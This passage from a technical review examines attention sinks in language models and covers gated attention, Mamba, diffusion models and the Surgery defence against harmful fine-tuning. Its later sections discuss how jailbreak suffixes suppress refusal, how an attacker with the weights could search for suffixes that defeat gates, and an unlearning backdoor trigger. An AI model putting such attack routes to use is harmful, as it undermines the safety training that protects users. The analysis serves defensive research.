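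Gates also made training more stable. In one test, a 48-layer model without a gate failed to train at a high learning rate, while the gated version trained normally and performed better than at a lower rate. The gates slowed the model by less than 2%, although Peng and colleagues note that gating needs extra memory during pretraining.

Adding a gate to a finished model works less well. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* compared ordinary fine-tuning of two Qwen3 models with fine-tuning that also added gates. The gated versions did worse on all five reported scores, by an average of 3.4 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 6.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter one. The paper's explanation is that the models had already learned to rely on their sinks and the new gates disrupted that. This is plausible, although the paper promotes a competing method.

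### Do the fixes hold in very long contexts?

Qiu and colleagues trained models to handle 32,000 tokens. At that length, the gate made almost no difference on RULER, a long-context benchmark (79.8 with the gate, 79.5 without). They then stretched the position encoding to cover 128,000 tokens, where the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. They suggest that sinks adapt poorly when the position encoding changes, but acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation.

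Two newer models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Kimi K3, use gated attention, and Kimi K3 accepts a million tokens. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use gated attention over the whole text. The other 69 keep a running summary of fixed size. Kimi K3's technical report gives benchmark scores at a million tokens but no measurements of sinks.

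Despite its title, the paper doesn't measure them at that length either. Its experiments use models with about a million parameters on texts of up to 768 tokens. Adding a gate lowered attention to the first token from 31.6% to 26.1%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The gates were still mostly open after 1,500 training steps, with an average value of 0.69, compared with 0.12 in Qiu and colleagues' model. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about Kimi K3, but it shows that putting a gate in the architecture doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

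The first token's percentage of attention can be misleading when comparing texts of different lengths, because even an equal split gives each token less in a longer text. In the same experiments, the ungated model's first token received 31.6% of attention in 96-token texts and 12.6% in 768-token texts, but its share rose from about 30 times to 97 times what an equal split would give it. A token that receives a low percentage of attention in a million-token text could therefore still be a very strong sink.

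Kimi K3 also uses attention residuals, a design in which each layer draws selectively on the outputs of earlier layers instead of receiving their running total. This design doesn't remove sinks by itself. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) found a pronounced first-token sink in small models with standard versions of the design, though this finding is based on visual inspection of one head's attention map.

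### Sinks in Mamba

If sinks came only from the rule that attention weights sum to one, a model without softmax shouldn't have any. Mamba is a type of language model with no attention at all. It reads a text from left to right and keeps a summary of fixed size, which it updates at each token. Its output at token $l$ can still be rewritten as a weighted sum of the tokens so far, and researchers call these weights hidden attention. In each channel, the weight on an earlier token $j$ is

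$$A_{lj} = (x_l^\top S\, x_j)\;\Delta(x_j)\,\exp\!\Big(-a\sum_{k=j+1}^{l}\Delta(x_k)\Big).$$

The first factor uses a learned matrix $S$ to measure how well the two tokens match. The step size $\Delta$ determines how strongly a token enters the summary, and the exponential reduces the weight of older tokens at a rate set by $a$.

Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues calculated these weights for Falcon-Mamba-7B in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026). The weights were spread fairly evenly in the first layer but concentrated on the first token in the deepest layers. The researchers also found a clear increase with depth when they applied an adapted version of Gu and colleagues' sink criterion to 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer.

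They also proved that, in a simplified version of Mamba, almost every starting arrangement of tokens ends with all of them pointing in the first token's direction or its exact opposite. The proof treats the layers as a continuous process and assumes all channels share the same settings.

This may not be the same phenomenon as a sink in a transformer. Mamba's weights can be negative and don't have to sum to one, so a large weight on the first token doesn't reduce the weights on the others. The theorem also describes tokens becoming more alike, whereas Barbero and colleagues argue that transformer sinks keep tokens distinct. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether the first token's contribution affects the output. Still, replacing softmax evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will treat its first token like any other.

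### A fixed sink for diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start with a row of placeholders called mask tokens and fill them in over many steps, several at a time, rather than writing from left to right. Every token can attend to every other, so no position is naturally the sink. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, found that the sink moves from step to step in two such models, LLaDA and Dream. It is often a mask token, which stops being available once the model fills it in. These sinks have short value vectors, with an average length of 2.4 in LLaDA compared with 7.6 for ordinary tokens.

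They gave the models a permanent sink by adding one token that every other token can attend to but that can attend only to itself. The added token is therefore constant, like BOS in an ordinary language model, and can't store anything about the text. The table shows their own models' average scores over eight benchmarks, calculated from the published results.

| Model | Unchanged | Added sink token | Gate |
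|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, converted from Qwen2.5 | 40.6 | 45.8 | 42.9 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, converted from Qwen2.5 | 53.9 | 55.4 | 47.2 |
| 0.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch | 34.4 | 39.9 | 37.7 |

The gate helped the two smaller models but badly hurt the 1.5-billion-parameter one. That model began as an ordinary language model, so this may be another case of gates disrupting what a model has already learned.

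The added token gives idle heads somewhere to attend, as the no-op theory predicts. Setting its value vector to zero in every layer made almost no difference. Neither did placing it at the end of the text or adding two or four tokens instead of one. Zhang and colleagues think the moving sinks made the models unstable, but they measured accuracy, not stability, and only in small models.

Registers in vision transformers also give idle attention heads somewhere to attend, but they can collect information from the whole image, so an auditor has to test what they hold. The added sink token is easier to audit because its content is the same for every input.

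### Surgery

*Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) leaves sinks in place and uses them to defend against harmful fine-tuning. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, then host the result. If some of that data contains harmful answers, the model can lose its tendency to refuse, and the company may not be able to tell which examples are responsible.

Surgery requires two extra sets of examples with the same kind of harmful requests. In one set the answers are harmful, and in the other they are refusals. For each set, Liu and colleagues identify the token that receives the most attention overall and calculate the average weight $\bar{\alpha}_h$ that the other tokens give it in head $h$. The difference between the two sets is the head's sink divergence:

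$$d_h = \bar{\alpha}_h(\text{harmful answers}) - \bar{\alpha}_h(\text{refusals})$$

A head that gives the sink 70% of its attention in harmful answers and 60% in refusals has a sink divergence of 0.1. During fine-tuning, Surgery adds a penalty for every head where this number is positive:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss on the customer's data} + \frac{\lambda}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\max(0, d_h)$$

Here $H$ is the set of all heads, and $\lambda$, usually 300, sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is meant to keep every head from attending to the sink more in harmful answers than in refusals.

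In the main test, the customer's data consisted of 1,000 examples, of which 90% were school mathematics problems and 10% were harmful. The table shows how often a classifier judged the fine-tuned models' answers to new harmful requests to be unsafe, and how accurate the models were at mathematics. For each model, the rival is whichever of six other defences led to the fewest unsafe answers.

| Model | Unsafe: no defence | Unsafe: best rival | Unsafe: Surgery | Maths: no defence | Maths: best rival | Maths: Surgery |
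|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.6% | 14.8% | 8.9% | 64.7% | 69.5% | 68.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.3% | 9.5% | 8.2% | 77.0% | 80.4% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3% | 17.2% | 11.3% | 90.7% | 90.8% | 89.7% |

These requests came from BeaverTails, the same collection as the harmful training examples, but Surgery also worked on requests from other collections. On HarmBench, it reduced Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers from 28.8% to 9.5%, compared with 20.8% for the best rival. On SorryBench, it reduced them from 30.9% to 13.0%, compared with 22.5% for the best rival.

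Surgery added only three minutes to an 11-minute training run and 5 GB to the 97 GB of memory used, but it is sensitive to its settings. Raising $\lambda$ from 300 to 500 nearly doubled Qwen2.5 14B's unsafe answers, to 22.2%, and lowered its mathematics score. At a tenth of the usual learning rate, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers only 1.5% of the time but solved just 19% of the mathematics problems, compared with 48% without Surgery.

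It is less clear that sinks are why Surgery works. Under one rival defence, the number of Llama 3 8B's 1,024 heads with positive sink divergence rose only from 553 to 580 as the share of harmful data rose from zero to half. The paper also contradicts itself about a key experiment. A heading and a figure caption report that switching off these heads made the model less harmful, but the text below the heading reports the opposite.

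Liu and colleagues suggest that after Surgery, heads tend to keep information related to refusal, because they attend more to the sink during refusals. But if the sink is BOS, as it usually is in Llama 3, it can't hold information about the request. The penalty may work simply because it trains the model to process harmful answers and refusals differently. Even when the customer's data contained nothing harmful, Surgery reduced unsafe answers from 15.1% to 5.5%. Penalising attention to another token in the same way would test whether the sink matters.

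Surgery also depends on the company controlling the fine-tuning, because someone who downloads an open model can leave out the penalty. A model with no sinks would give Surgery little to measure, so a developer might have to choose between removing sinks and using Surgery.

### Which weaknesses would go away?

The repeated-word failure is the weakness that removing or regulating sinks is most likely to fix. In the models that Yona and colleagues studied, a neuron that creates the normal sink also turns repeated words into false sinks. A model trained with a gate or a built-in sink may never develop such a neuron.

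But the instruction would still get less attention as the number of copies grows. Adding a constant to the softmax denominator reduces the instruction's share further, and a gate doesn't change the attention weights. After enough copies, a sink-free model could therefore still fail to follow the user's request, even if it no longer treated the copies as first tokens.

There is less reason to expect gates and built-in sinks to protect against jailbreak suffixes. The suffix sinks that suppress refusal seem to do so by passing information to later tokens, while gates and built-in sinks replace sink tokens that pass on almost nothing. An attacker who has the weights can also search for a suffix that keeps the gates open or draws higher attention scores than the built-in sink. Weakening the suffix's own sinks did reduce attacks, but that defence targets those sinks directly, and removing the sink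 at BOS wouldn't weaken them.

The unlearning backdoor would probably still work too, since an early trigger can influence the whole prompt with or without a sink. Suppressing the attention pattern typical of sinks has already failed to block the image attack.

Attention maps would look cleaner, but a gate can make them misleading in a new way. Suppose that a gated head gives 80% of its attention to the word "not" while its gate lets through 2% of its output. The map would suggest that "not" was important, although the head wrote almost nothing. This could be common, since the gates in Qiu and colleagues' best model let through only 12% on average. To correct the map, an auditor would have to include the gate when measuring each token's contribution:

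$$\big\lVert \big(g_i \odot \alpha_{ij} v_j\big) W_O \big\rVert,$$

where $g_i$ is the gate's value at token $i$. A built-in sink is easier to interpret, because an idle head's weights on real tokens add up to much less than one, as long as nobody rescales them.

Removing or regulating sinks would leave filler computation largely unaffected, because the answer could still attend to the filler tokens. However, in a test by Baherwani and colleagues, filler helped Qwen3-235B even when the filler tokens couldn't attend to the question. If the filler helped by giving idle heads a better sink, a model with a built-in sink might gain less from it.

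Most of these predictions are untested. Qiu and colleagues tested language modelling, knowledge, mathematics, coding and long contexts, but not jailbreaks or repeated words. OpenAI tested gpt-oss against jailbreaks, but not alongside an otherwise identical model without the learned sink scores, so we can't tell from the results what effect those scores had. Su and colleagues also say the field still needs standard benchmarks for methods that reduce sinks.

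Qiu and colleagues have released sink-free models, so other researchers could already test them with long runs of repeated words. To test jailbreaks fairly, they would first need to give a gated and an ungated model the same safety training, then search for new suffixes against each, because suffixes don't always transfer between models.
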